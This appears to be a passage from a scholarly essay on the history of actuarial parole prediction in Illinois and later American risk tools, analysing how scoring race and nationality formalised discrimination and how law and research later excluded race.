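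Ohlin also reported experiments in which following the table closely made selections up to 36 per cent more accurate than ignoring it. This is an estimate of what a board could gain, not evidence of how closely the Illinois board followed the table. The prisoners he quotes attributed the board's decisions to newspapers, prosecutors, victims' relatives, a lack of money or friends, and whim. One thought the members must throw the files in front of a fan and parole the prisoners whose files landed right side up. None of them mentioned a score, though Ohlin chose the quotations and prisoners may not have known that scores existed.

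### What a score could do to a prisoner

Burgess and Ohlin published violation rates for men who had been released. Neither the 1936 address nor the 1951 manual compares how often the board paroled Black and white applicants, or how long similar men of each race served. Neither Harcourt nor Stevenson and Cox cite such a comparison in their accounts of the Illinois board. The effect of the race and nationality points on time in prison is therefore unknown.

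Researchers continued to study only parolees. Johnsen (2019), in a prize-winning undergraduate paper, observes that even the criminologist Daniel Glaser's article "Who Gets Probation and Parole" judged methods by whether parolees later violated parole. The article's data did not include prisoners whom a board had refused parole.

A before-and-after comparison for 1933 would be hard to interpret because the governor had also appointed a new board. The later change of tables would give a better test. Joliet and Menard stopped scoring race and nationality by about 1950, while Pontiac apparently kept using its old table. If the points had affected parole decisions, the gap in time served between Black and white prisoners should have narrowed at Joliet and Menard relative to Pontiac. The test would still be imperfect because Pontiac's prisoners were younger.

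An advisory score can matter even if it changes few decisions. Suppose a prisoner has a hearing every year, and a worse score lowers his chance of release at each one from 60 to 50 per cent. His average wait after the first hearing rises from eight months to a year, so he spends four more months in prison on average, even though the board still has a 50 per cent chance of releasing him at each hearing despite the score.

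A mark for race would also have counted at every hearing, because Ohlin's actuaries rescored a man each time he applied. He could improve his score by finding a suitable job, getting more letters from his family or impressing the psychiatrist, but a Black youth at Pontiac could not have removed the mark for being Black.

Boards often did not want to release two accomplices at once, in case they went back to crime together, and Ohlin recommended using the scores to decide who should go first. If the two men had the same record but fathers of different nationalities, one point for nationality could decide the order. Ohlin also advised boards to take special care at two places in the table, one where the expected violation rate rose above the average and one where it passed 50 per cent. In the Joliet table in use in 1936, a single point could move a man across either threshold.

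Illinois also sent copies of the scores to parole supervisors, so that an officer knew in advance which men were rated likely to fail. Burgess thought the officer's job was then to prevent the failure. But closer supervision could also lead to more warrants, and each warrant would raise the recorded violation rate of the man's group in the next table. How often this happened is uncertain. In their introduction to Ohlin's manual, Burgess and Sellin wrote that nobody had yet used prediction systematically in supervision.

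The effect may not always have been harmful. Ohlin argued that board members without a table relied on a few striking cases, which gave weight to their prejudices. A member who distrusted Black applicants in general might have been persuaded by a Black man's good score, even with a point lost for race, and that man would have been better off than without the table.

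## The argument that prediction without causes formalised discrimination

Even if a prediction table is accurate and a board treats its scores only as advice, the result may still be discrimination. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. A characteristic gets into the table because it correlates with recorded violations, and nobody has to show why.
2. Unequal treatment of a group can produce that correlation.
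3. The board reads the score as a fact about the prisoner, so the effects of other people's treatment of him count as a trait of his.
4. The score comes from a scientific study, so people accept a judgement that they might have challenged if an official had made it in his own words.

On this view, a prediction can discriminate even if nobody who makes or uses it is prejudiced. The sociologist counts past outcomes and the parole board consults the results, but a prisoner loses a point because of how employers or police treated others of his race or national origin.

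Correlation was certainly enough for Burgess, who asked only whether a nationality's violation rate was above or below average. Vold likewise set out to replace parole boards' "common sense judgments" with more systematic use of what was already in the parole files. Neither method required its builder to explain why a factor predicted violation.

Unequal treatment can produce a correlation in two ways. Officials may detect more violations in one group than in another that behaves the same. Unequal treatment can also make one group violate parole more often, so that the correlation appears even in correct records. If employers turn away Black applicants, and men without work break parole more often, then Black parolees will violate parole more often. In a study published in 2003, the sociologist Devah Pager sent young men with matched qualifications to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee.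 Among those who reported a criminal record, 17 per cent of the white applicants got a call back, compared with 5 per cent of the Black applicants. These figures come from seventy years after Burgess, but Chicago's employers are very unlikely to have been fairer in the 1920s.

A group's expected rate of 40 per cent could reflect a man's character or his circumstances, and the statistics do not show which. Stevenson and Cox give the example of a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich. He is at high risk of stealing it, but nobody would propose prison when they could feed him. Stevenson and Cox found almost no discussion in the early studies of what the scores were supposed to measure. A parole board that thinks the risk lies in the man will keep him in prison, while one that thinks it lies in his situation may look for a job or a different neighbourhood for him.

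There is less evidence for the claim about scientific authority. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argues in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019) that sentencing tools made it easier to see racial inequalities in punishment as natural, "under the auspice of scientific objectivity". Her history begins in the 1960s, so it does not show how the Illinois board of the 1930s reacted to scores. Board members did tell Ohlin that the reports gave them confidence, but they may have deferred to the scores or simply found that the scores confirmed what they already thought. Modern research has also found staff adjusting scores to fit their own opinion of an offender, which they would be unlikely to do if they treated the scores as final.

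### An example with jobs

Suppose there are 1,000 white and 1,000 Black prisoners, and 70 per cent of the white men and 30 per cent of the Black men have a job to go to on release. Whatever their race, 20 per cent of men with jobs violate parole, compared with 40 per cent of men without jobs.

| | White men | White violators | Black men | Black violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a job | 700 | 140 | 300 | 60 |
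| Without a job | 300 | 120 | 700 | 280 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 1,000 | 340 (34%) |

The overall violation rate is 30 per cent, so under the Burgess method every white man earns a point for his race and no Black man does. Race predicts violation in this example, although only jobs affect it.

If the files contain nothing about jobs, race is the best clue available. Suppose the board will release half the men and chooses by race. It releases all the white men, and 260 of them violate parole. If it had known who had jobs and released those 1,000 men, 200 would have violated. Choosing by race leads to 60 more violations. It also keeps 300 Black men with a 20 per cent risk in prison, while 300 white men with a 40 per cent risk go home.

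#### Jobs recorded well

If the files record jobs correctly, race adds nothing to the prediction. For both races, the violation rate is 20 per cent among men with jobs and 40 per cent among men without them, so a regression that included both race and employment would give race a weight of zero.

The Burgess method would still count race, because it scores each factor separately. A white man with a job gets two points and a Black man without one gets none. Everyone else gets one point:

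| Points | Who they are | Expected violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 white men with jobs | 20 |
| 1 | 300 white men without jobs and 300 Black men with jobs | 30 |
| 0 | 700 Black men without jobs | 40 |

A Black man with a job has the same 20 per cent risk as a white man with a job, but the table shows the board a rate of 30 per cent for him. It also shows 30 per cent for a white man without a job, whose risk is 40 per cent. The table would still pass validation, because the next 2,000 men would violate parole at about the same three rates.

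#### Jobs recorded badly

If clerks wrongly record whether a man has a job in one case in five, at random and equally often for both races, some men listed as having jobs will not have them. This will be true of a larger share of the Black men listed as having jobs, because a larger share of Black men have no job to begin with.

| | White men's violation rate (%) | Black men's violation rate (%) |
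|---|---|---|
| Listed as having a job | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Listed as having no job | 32.6 | 38.1 |

Race now predicts violation even among men with the same entry in their files, and a regression would add 5.4 percentage points to a Black man's expected rate. The clerks' mistakes produce all of this difference. It would be eight points with no information on jobs and 3.2 points if the clerks misclassified one man in ten. When researchers in Illinois classified a sample of prisoners' job prospects twice, the two classifications agreed in 90 per cent of cases, so some error of this kind was normal.

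If the clerks had instead recorded everything correctly except half of the Black men's jobs, perhaps because employers had hired them informally, then 36.5 per cent of the Black men listed as jobless would violate parole, compared with 40 per cent of the white men. Being Black would then count as an advantage among men listed as jobless. The weight on race in a table like this therefore depends on what the clerks failed to record.

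#### Jobs provided

If somebody finds work for all 2,000 men, 400 of them violate parole instead of 600, and the difference between the races disappears. A table based on the earlier men would still forecast 26 per cent for white men and 34 per cent for Black men. Both forecasts would be too high, and the error for Black men would be more than twice as large.

This works only if having a job keeps a man out of trouble. Suppose instead that reliable men are better at both finding jobs and keeping parole, and that the job itself has no effect. The original figures would be the same, but the men who had been without jobs would still violate parole at a rate of 40 per cent after getting them. Counting past parolees cannot distinguish these two possibilities unless the files also record reliability.

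The Illinois data suggest that the truth lay somewhere in between. The highest violation rate for any subclass in Ohlin's twelve-factor table was 65 per cent, for men with an "inadequate" parole job. A man fell into this subclass if he had only a vague idea of what work he might do, or had arranged a job that did not suit his experience and ability. Having no job arranged did not count against him. The factor probably measured in part how realistic a man's plans were, which an employer could not have supplied.

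Experiments have since tested whether providing jobs reduces reoffending, and the results are disappointing. In 2005 Christy Visher and colleagues reviewed eight randomised trials of employment programmes for people with criminal records and found no significant reduction in rearrests. In 2000 Christopher Uggen analysed a large American trial from the 1970s and found that a job reduced crime among people over 26 but not among younger ones. So employment seems to matter for some people, but much less than a comparison of employed and unemployed parolees would suggest.

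### What the builders knew about causes

In 1951 Ohlin wanted factors that reflected the real influences on a parolee, but admitted that "we do not know exactly what the influences or causes of violation are". Nobody could change one condition for parolees and hold the others constant, as a physicist could in an experiment. Ohlin still thought that the best factors had come from researchers who started from theories of crime, and he expected better factors to improve the forecasts more than better arithmetic would.

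Three years later Schuessler complained that research since the war had been "almost exclusively on methodological matters". Researchers had studied how many factors to use, how to weight them and how to measure a table's efficiency, but had mostly neglected the conditions that affect a man's behaviour on parole. Schuessler made an exception for Daniel Glaser, who had started from the idea that men who identified with crime as a way of life would be more likely to violate parole. Glaser scored men on seven items chosen to detect this identification, and his table was somewhat more efficient than Ohlin's, which used twelve.

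Schuessler wanted to know more about causes because the forecasts were poor, and he did not complain that the tables were unfair. He defended the actuarial method as "indifferent to the nature of the data", since better data would produce better tables. But the same indifference let a sociologist score a man's race in the same way as his work record. Schuessler's article lists nationality among Burgess's items without comment.

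Burgess and Sellin went further towards a remedy in their introduction to Ohlin's manual. They described an ideal parole plan, in which a man's family is waiting for him, his old employer has kept a place for him, he joins a club of law-abiding people, and he has wholesome recreation and a parole officer he trusts. They suggested scoring each man's actual plan against this ideal, with up to five points for each condition. Unlike a father's nationality, these were things an officer could try to improve before the man left prison. They proposed using this score alongside one based on the man's background, so the older kind of factor would have remained.

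### The modern form of the argument

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, applied the argument to the risk assessments that American courts use today. They object to the purpose of the tools. A regression identifies variables that predict rearrest, and the analyst does not need to know why they do so. This may be enough for deciding whom to detain, but it is not enough for reducing crime, because changing a variable that merely predicts rearrest may have no effect.

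An example from Seth Prins and Adam Reich illustrates the argument. Intensive policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests and makes residents resent the police. In a risk assessment, hostile attitudes, which psychologists call "antisocial cognition", may then strongly predict rearrest. Sending people to therapy for these attitudes will not reduce rearrests, because the police are still making them. The assessment treats residents' reaction to heavy policing as a personal defect, even without race as an input.

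A cause that everybody shares will also not show up in a prediction table. Suppose that none of the prisoners in the jobs example had work to go to. All of them would have the same 40 per cent risk, and a researcher looking for factors that separated violators from the rest would discard employment. Yet if lack of work really raised their risk, finding them jobs would halve the number of violations. Prins and Reich make this point about poverty and other disadvantages that most people in the criminal justice system share. These disadvantages can explain why a whole group has a high crime rate even though they do little to predict which of its members will be arrested again.

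The article's history is less reliable. Barabas and colleagues describe the instruments of the 1920s as clinical judgements with no statistical check and date statistical assessment from the 1970s, but Burgess's table was statistical from the beginning. This correction helps their case, because researchers were choosing factors by correlation alone forty years before regression came into use in parole.

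They propose using machine learning to find promising variables, then running experiments to test whether changing them reduces crime. One survey they cite found that only 16 per cent of evaluations of American criminal justice programmes had used randomised experiments. The Gluecks' later work shows why such tests are needed. In the 1950s they promoted a table for identifying future delinquents among young schoolchildren, and at least a few American schools adopted it. According to Stevenson and Cox, later evaluations found that the table did predict delinquency, but that the programmes for the children it identified mostly failed to prevent it. The programmes were often thin, so their failure does not prove that prevention was impossible, but it does show that predicting delinquency accurately gives little guidance on how to prevent it.

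Later writers have paid more attention to how forecasts are used. Stevenson and Cox cite Sandra Mayson's 2019 argument that bias would be much less of a worry if officials used the scores to distribute help. A Black man without a job would then get a place on an employment scheme because of his score, whereas under the Illinois system his race and unemployment counted towards keeping him in prison.

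### Forecasting without causes

Defenders of prediction reply that many good decisions require no knowledge of causes. In a 2015 article, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues compared deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision requires only a forecast, but the rain dance decision requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. They argue that many policy decisions are like the umbrella decision. A judge deciding whom to detain before trial has to predict who will fail to appear, and why they would fail to may not matter.

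There is strong evidence for this view. In a later study of bail in New York City, the same group used a simulation to estimate that an algorithm could have reduced pre-trial crime, which includes missed court dates, by up to a quarter without jailing more people. The algorithm did not use race, and its developers did not identify any causes.

The Illinois figures also partly support the defenders. The old table, which Schuessler called "equipped with memory but not foresight", forecast too many violations once the rates fell, but Ohlin could correct it every year without knowing what had caused the change. The rates had fallen in much the same proportion at nearly every score, so the table still ranked the men correctly. This is evidence against the view that a table without causes will collapse when conditions change. However, Ohlin had checked all the men together, so his finding does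 not show that the point for race stayed accurate.

The umbrella comparison is imperfect for parole because a parole board affects the risk it is trying to forecast, while carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. The board can require a man to have a job before he leaves, choose where he will live or decide how closely an officer will watch him. He may also lose his family ties and his chance of work if he stays in prison longer. To make these choices, the board needs to know what would happen under each alternative, which a table of past violation rates does not show.

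The reply also fails to justify using race in particular. If a forecaster needs only accurate predictions, the jobs example shows that recording jobs properly is better than scoring race. Race can improve accuracy when the records are poor, but a board that used it for that reason would be putting Black prisoners at a disadvantage because of gaps in its own files.

### Causal models can also discriminate

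Knowing the causes would not have guaranteed fair treatment. Even if an experiment had proved that unemployment causes parole violations, a board that released only men with jobs would still have released 700 of the white men in the example and 300 of the Black men. Its rule would have been accurate and had a sound causal basis, but it would also have kept Black men in prison because employers had refused to hire them. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this "compounding injustice", which means using the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to disadvantage the victim again.

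Race can itself cause a recorded violation. Suppose that parole agents return otherwise law-abiding Black parolees to prison for minor breaches more often than white ones. An experimenter could demonstrate this by giving agents files that differed only in the parolee's race. Being Black would then be a cause of recorded violations, and a correct causal model of the official outcome would have to include race. The model's builder would need a moral rather than a statistical reason to leave race out of the score.

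Causal research can also concentrate on the wrong causes. Researchers can randomly assign prisoners to therapy much more easily than they can assign neighbourhoods to less policing or better schools. A programme of experiments might therefore produce excellent evidence about prisoners' attitudes and very little about the conditions they came from. Barabas and colleagues see the same narrow focus in existing tools, whose developers prefer psychological factors partly because a treatment plan can address them. They recommend adding interviews and fieldwork to the experiments. This would help researchers notice other causes but would not make those causes easier to test.

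This reply weakens the claim that causal knowledge would have been enough, but much of the original criticism still holds. If an experimenter had shown that agents returned Black parolees to prison more readily for minor breaches, the state would have had a practice to correct, whereas Black parolees' higher violation rate alone would only have added another point to the prediction table.

### Theories the builders already held

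The early researchers did have theories about crime. Ohlin thought a man behaved according to his idea of himself, which depended on how other people treated him. He used this to explain his "social type" factor, in which none of the men classed as "erring citizens" had violated parole, compared with 48 per cent of the drug addicts. If he was right, a man whom others treated as a criminal because of his race might come to act like one, and the prediction table would then count the effect against him. The theory gave Ohlin reason to distrust racial differences in violation rates, though he did not draw that conclusion in his manual.

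Some of the other theories were hostile to the people the researchers studied. Charlotte Klein, whose 1935 thesis compared Black and white girls on parole, attributed delinquency to the strain that girls of low intelligence felt in a complicated society, and she thought low intelligence was especially common among the Black girls. Courtlandt van Vechten, another Chicago student, studied 1,000 boys from a private institution and included "constitutional inferiority" among his predictors. Relying more on their causal ideas would not have made these writers fairer.

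Vold's views are harder to establish. Stevenson and Cox write that he attributed crime more to innate flaws of character than to the company people kept. In 1939 he chaired a committee that recommended confining "sexual psychopaths" indefinitely in Minnesota and suggested more experiments with sterilisation. But in the preface to his 1931 book, Vold credited his basic point of view in criminology to Edwin Sutherland, who became the best-known advocate of the theory that people learn crime from their associates. He may have changed his mind or, like many people at the time, combined the two ideas, but his views did not lead him to record race.

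So a lack of theory cannot be the only fault. Relying on correlation even protected Italians from bad theories by giving them favourable scores that eugenicists would have denied them.

The builders of the early instruments did not have to apply their theories to the factors they scored. Burgess's own model of the city tied crime to poor districts, which gave him a reason to doubt that nationality caused anything and to compare men of different nationalities from the same kind of neighbourhood. His method did not require that comparison, so he gave one point for neighbourhood and another for nationality.

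## Why race was taken out of the instruments

Illinois stopped scoring race and national origin at Joliet and Menard around 1950 because the factor had failed Lloyd Ohlin's statistical tests. Federal researchers left race out of their instruments in the 1970s for ethical reasons. Lawyers today usually give a constitutional reason, although no court is known to have ordered a parole board to remove race from a prediction table. The statistical reason is the least secure of the three, because a factor that fails the tests in one sample may pass them in the next.

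### Ohlin's tests

Ohlin had information on 27 factors and kept 12 for his 1951 table. One of the 15 he rejected was "nationality and racial origin". Four of its six subclasses recorded which of a man's parents, if either, had been born in America, and the other two were "Race, Negro" and "Race, white or other". Ohlin also rejected the neighbourhood where a man had lived at the time of his offence and the one he would return to, both of which had subclasses for Black and immigrant areas. His tests therefore removed all three factors on which a Black youth could have lost a mark in Tibbitts's table.

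Ohlin counted a subclass only if its violation rate differed from the average by a wide margin and by more than chance would readily produce. A second classification of the same men also had to agree closely with the first, and the subclass's violation rate had to stay on the same side of the average over several periods. He dropped any factor closely correlated with a better one. Before rejecting a factor, he tried combining its subclasses in different ways.

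He did not record which test race failed. It probably did not fail the test for consistent classification, since Vold's two readings had agreed on every foreign-born man. It could have failed the test against chance, but only if the gap between Black men and the others was small. If a fifth of the 4,941 men were Black, as in Burgess's sample, a gap of little more than three percentage points would have been enough to pass.

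The test for a wide margin was harder. On family interest and social type, every subclass Ohlin counted had a violation rate about ten points or more from the average of 28 per cent. On family interest, he counted the men whose relatives were very active (5 per cent) and those whose relatives never wrote or visited (40 per cent), but not the groups at 24, 31 and 33 per cent. On social type, he counted the "floaters" (39 per cent) but not the "ne'er-do-wells" (34 per cent).

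The violation rate of Black parolees was therefore probably within about ten points of the average, or did not stay consistently above or below it. Alternatively, another factor carried the same information, in which case the table may still have separated Black from white prisoners through a proxy. None of these explanations involves a judgement that scoring race was wrong. Ohlin listed race with age, marital status and venereal infection, and rejected them all on the same grounds. He also advised retesting the factors every year, so race could have returned to the table if the violation rates had moved apart.

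### Did national origin disappear after the war?

The timing of Ohlin's omission fits a postwar move away from national origin in Illinois, at least at Joliet and Menard. There is only weak support for the idea that American criminologists more widely dropped the category after the Second World War, or that they did so because Nazi Germany had discredited such classifications.

Ohlin disclosed the change by publishing the rejected factor and its subclasses in an appendix. He gave a statistical reason for it and did not mention the war. The factor's weakness also has a simpler explanation. Congress had sharply restricted immigration in 1924, and the share of Americans born abroad fell from 11.6 per cent in 1930 to 6.9 per cent in 1950. Ohlin's version of the factor no longer distinguished Italians from Irishmen and recorded only whether a man's parents were immigrants, which Hakeem had already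 found to be a poor predictor among white burglars.

In their 1950 study of juvenile delinquency, the Gluecks matched 500 delinquents with 500 other juveniles on age, intelligence, ethnic background and neighbourhood, according to a review of earlier research by the Michigan Department of Corrections (1978). Ethnic background therefore could not distinguish the two groups. The Gluecks matched the groups to study causes, so the matching is little evidence of whether they thought scoring ethnicity was wrong.

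National origin left the Illinois table around 1950, but American officials and researchers kept using it in prediction under other names. *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index* (Wenk, Halatyn and Springer, 1976), a federally funded study in California, divided parolees into white, Black and Mexican-American groups. In the 1990s, a psychologist told Texas juries that being Hispanic made a defendant more likely to be dangerous.

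### The federal exclusion

By the 1970s, doubts about parole tables were more often ethical. In 1974 Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, reported on a project with the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners left prison. They wrote that few boards used such tables, and that the main doubt was about the "ethics" of using them in decisions about individuals. This worry applied to actuarial instruments in general, but race made it more acute, because the project's exercises found that the tables influenced decision-makers' judgements of risk and may have shifted the average time prisoners served.

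Gottfredson and colleagues described removing race in working papers they prepared in 1977 for the US Parole Commission, the board's successor. They began with 42 variables that appeared to predict outcomes among the 607 men used to build the instruments, then cut the list to 28. They removed race and age at first arrest for "ethical considerations", and dropped other variables that were insignificant, unreliable, hard to interpret or too similar to others.

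Race was therefore among the variables that had appeared to predict parole outcomes. It had probably passed the significance test too, since the researchers listed insignificant variables under a separate heading. By excluding race, they gave up whatever accuracy it would have added, whereas Ohlin had dropped a factor that proved useless in his tests.

The papers do not explain what made a variable unethical. A prisoner's inability to change it cannot have been the only reason, because the 28-item scale included age at first conviction, which prisoners cannot change either. The researchers may have objected to race in itself, and to early arrests because an arrest needs only a police officer's suspicion, while a conviction requires a court to find someone guilty.

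There was some evidence that leaving race out would reduce accuracy only slightly. Wenk and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each of their three racial groups, so that work record, for example, could count for more in one group than in another. Different items predicted outcomes in different groups, but the separate regressions did not improve the forecasts. The study tested whether each race needed its own formula, not whether adding a point for race to a single formula would help. Its formulas also predicted poorly. The best method explained only 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes among the men used to build it and 2 per cent among new men.

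### The Salient Factor Score

The Board of Parole put its risk estimate into practice as the Salient Factor Score, a nine-item scale running from 0 to 11 on which a high score meant a good risk. The 1977 papers list the items, and race and national origin are not among them:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Convictions, including the current one | 2 for one, 1 for two or three, 0 for more |
| Earlier imprisonments | 2 for none, 1 for one or two, 0 for more |
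| Age when first sent to an institution | 1 if 18 or over |
| Current offence | 1 if not car theft |
| Earlier parole | 1 if never revoked |
| Drugs | 1 if no use of opiates or sedatives |
| Schooling | 1 if twelfth grade or higher |
| Work in the last two years outside | 1 if more than six months |
| Planned home | 1 if with wife or children |

In Illinois the score had been only advisory. The federal guidelines were a grid that gave a normal range of months in prison for each combination of offence seriousness and score. Examiners could depart from the range if they gave reasons. A point for race could have moved a prisoner to a different range, so its effect would have been more direct than in Illinois.

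The board sorted prisoners into four bands: poor (0 to 3), fair (4 to 5), good (6 to 8) and very good (9 to 11). In the 1977 test group of 616 men, 99 per cent of those rated very good stayed out of trouble, as did 83 per cent of those rated good, 71 per cent of those rated fair and 70 per cent of those rated poor. The score therefore identified the safest men very well but barely distinguished fair risks from poor ones, although prisoners rated poor could expect to serve longest.

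The federal system has since abandoned parole for new offenders. In 1984 Congress set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines and required the guidelines to be "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. This turned the exclusion that researchers had made on ethical grounds in 1977 into a legal duty, though for sentences instead of parole. Some states kept their own parole scores. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues, 2020) lists Connecticut among them, with an instrument also called the Salient Factor Score.

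### Michigan and Virginia

Michigan introduced risk screening for parole and prison security in 1976 and revised it in January 1978. Its researchers took a random half of the men paroled in 1971, about 2,200 people, and coded about 350 variables for each. A computer program tried every variable and divided the men by the one that best separated those who committed a violent felony on parole from the rest. It then repeated the search within each group.

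The procedure sorted men into five groups. In the highest-risk group, 40 per cent had committed a violent felony on parole, compared with 2 per cent in the lowest-risk group and 10.5 per cent overall. The screening sheet for violence covered the current offence, serious misconduct in prison, a first arrest before the age of fifteen, a reported juvenile felony and whether the man had ever married. A second sheet, for property crime, also covered drug use.

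Neither sheet included race. The researchers knew each man's race (48 per cent of the sample were white) and used it as a control when checking whether other correlations were misleading. It is unclear why race is missing from the sheets. The program selected only the strongest variable at each step, even when another was almost as strong, so race could have been related to violence without being chosen. The researchers may also have withheld it from the program.

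Michigan did use age at first arrest, which the federal researchers thought was unethical. Among men imprisoned for robbery, rape or murder who had a record of serious misconduct, those first arrested at fifteen or older had a 20.7 per cent rate of violent felony. Those first arrested before fifteen had a 40 per cent rate, and the state labelled them "very high risk". The label could delay a prisoner's parole. He received a copy of his sheet and could ask for a hearing to dispute the facts on it.

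Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, which judges began to use statewide in 2002, is the clearest case of deliberate exclusion. It identified people who faced prison or jail under the sentencing guidelines but seemed safe enough for an alternative. Brian Ostrom and colleagues, who evaluated the tool that year, reported that race had been a significant predictor in the state's data. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission removed it anyway because it considered race a stand-in for poverty, poor schooling, unstable families and a lack of jobs.

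The commission left race out partly because it thought race predicted reoffending only through conditions that were more common among Black Virginians. But the original tool still scored unemployment, marital status, age and sex, so the commission did not exclude everything a defendant could not control.

### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and the courts hold the federal government to the same standard. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) explains how this applies to prediction. Race and national origin are suspect classifications, so a government that treats people differently because of either must satisfy *strict scrutiny* by showing that the policy serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Classifications by sex need only be substantially related to an important objective.

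The rule did not always protect people from group predictions. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a curfew for people of Japanese ancestry, and in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) it upheld their exclusion from the West Coast. The government based its prediction on national origin, arguing that some members of the group might be disloyal and that officials could not quickly tell which. The Court accepted this argument while the Illinois actuaries were scoring prisoners by race and nationality, and a challenge to their tables might well have failed too. In 2018 the Court said that *Korematsu* had been gravely wrong the day it was decided.

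Today a state that scored race would probably argue that doing so made predictions more accurate and so prevented crime. Preventing crime is important, but the state would have to show that scoring race is necessary to achieve it. The gain in accuracy is usually small, and better records of facts such as employment could provide much of that gain without using race.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court decision that ended race-conscious university admissions, made the use of race in these instruments even harder to defend. The Court said that, outside education, its precedents had recognised only two interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Slightly improving forecasts of parole violations falls under neither. The Court also held that race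 may never count against an applicant, as it does when an instrument lowers a person's score because of race.

An accurate group average is not enough to justify treating members of the group differently. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles pension scheme that required women to contribute almost 15 per cent more than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the average, but the Court held that the scheme broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964, since many women do not live as long as the average man and would have paid more for no extra benefit. In 1884 Julius Chappelle had persuaded Massachusetts to accept much the same argument about race in life insurance.

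In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Police had arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18 per cent of women that age, and the Court held that a 2 per cent rate was too low to justify restricting all young men. A parole table could show a closer fit, as when 40 per cent of one racial group and 26 per cent of another violate parole. But a table that marked down the first group for race would penalise the 60 per cent of its members who would not have violated parole, and it would face a stricter test than the beer law did, because that law classified people by sex.

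Some lawyers think the usual view is too sweeping. Yang and Dobbie cite Sonja Starr as its leading advocate, and Aziz Huq and Richard Primus among its critics. Primus points out that officials do not always trigger strict scrutiny when they identify people by race, as when police circulate a witness's description of a suspect. But a witness describes one particular person, whereas a parole table used the record of other people of the same race.

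When Yang and Dobbie wrote, no court had decided how these principles apply to predictive algorithms. All the commonly used tools already excluded race, so nobody had a reason to sue over it.

### Race as evidence of future danger

Courts had to address the use of race as a predictor when an expert witness relied on it. A Texas jury can impose a death sentence only if it finds that the defendant would probably commit further violence and remain a threat to society. Walter Quijano, a clinical psychologist, testified on this question in several capital cases in the 1990s and treated race or ethnicity as one of the statistical factors.

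Victor Hugo Saldaño, an Argentine, was one of the defendants. Quijano testified for the prosecution that Hispanic people were over-represented in prison, which he treated as a sign of future dangerousness. The jury sentenced Saldaño to death. When *Saldaño v. Texas* reached the US Supreme Court in 2000, the state's attorney general, John Cornyn, conceded that using ethnicity had been an error, and the Court sent the case back. In 2001 Texas legislators barred prosecutors from offering race or ethnicity as evidence that a defendant was likely to commit crimes. A second jury also sentenced Saldaño to death.

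Cornyn's office identified six similar cases. Texas agreed to new sentencing hearings in five of them but fought the sixth, Duane Buck's. Buck had murdered his former girlfriend and a man in 1995. The state argued that his case was different because his own lawyers had called Quijano as a witness, although the defence had also called Quijano in at least two of the other five.

Quijano thought Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison. But his report listed seven statistical factors, including "Race. Black: Increased probability", and he explained that Black people were over-represented among violent offenders. The prosecutor had him confirm the point on cross-examination. The jurors asked to see the psychological reports during deliberations, and then sentenced Buck to death.

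Over-representation was a worse basis for a forecast than anything in Burgess's table, which at least counted how many men of each nationality violated parole. The jury needed to know what share of Black men like Buck would commit violence in prison, but over-representation shows only what share of violent prisoners are Black. Few Black men like Buck could be violent in prison even if most violent prisoners were Black.

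In *Buck v. Davis* (2017) the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Buck because his lawyers had represented him incompetently, so the case was not strictly a ruling on equal protection. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant was dangerous because of his race, and added, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." Buck later pleaded guilty under an agreement that gave him a life sentence.

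The ruling also weakens the defence that a score is only advice or that race is only one factor among many. Texas argued that Quijano had mentioned race too briefly to affect the outcome. Roberts replied that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses", particularly when an expert lends his authority to a racial stereotype. A prison actuary who gave a parole board a score that included a point for race would be doing something similar, although a board that reads many reports may be harder to sway than a jury deciding one case.

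### The law in 2026

A parole board that counted race or national origin against prisoners in 2026 would almost certainly lose in court. The law on sex is less settled. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as one factor among several, as long as it did not decide the sentence. Eric Loomis objected that COMPAS took sex into account, but the court accepted the use of sex because it made the score more accurate. Loomis had based his challenge on due process rather than equal protection.

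Inputs that are merely correlated with race are much easier to defend. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone claiming an equal protection violation has had to prove that officials meant to discriminate, not just that the results were unequal. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Georgia study that found killers of white victims were about four times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld McCleskey's death sentence, because the study did not prove discrimination in his own case.

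Brenner and colleagues describe one attempt to overcome this problem. A Wisconsin prisoner named Henderson sued over the use of COMPAS in parole decisions, claiming that officials knew it was biased against Black people and had refused to pay for a corrected version. In 2020 a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether it was true.

Federal regulations used to go further than the Constitution. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which many state prison and parole systems do. From 1966 the Justice Department's rules also forbade methods that had the *effect* of discriminating, without requiring proof of intent. This is called disparate-impact liability. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue under these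 rules, which left only the government to enforce them.

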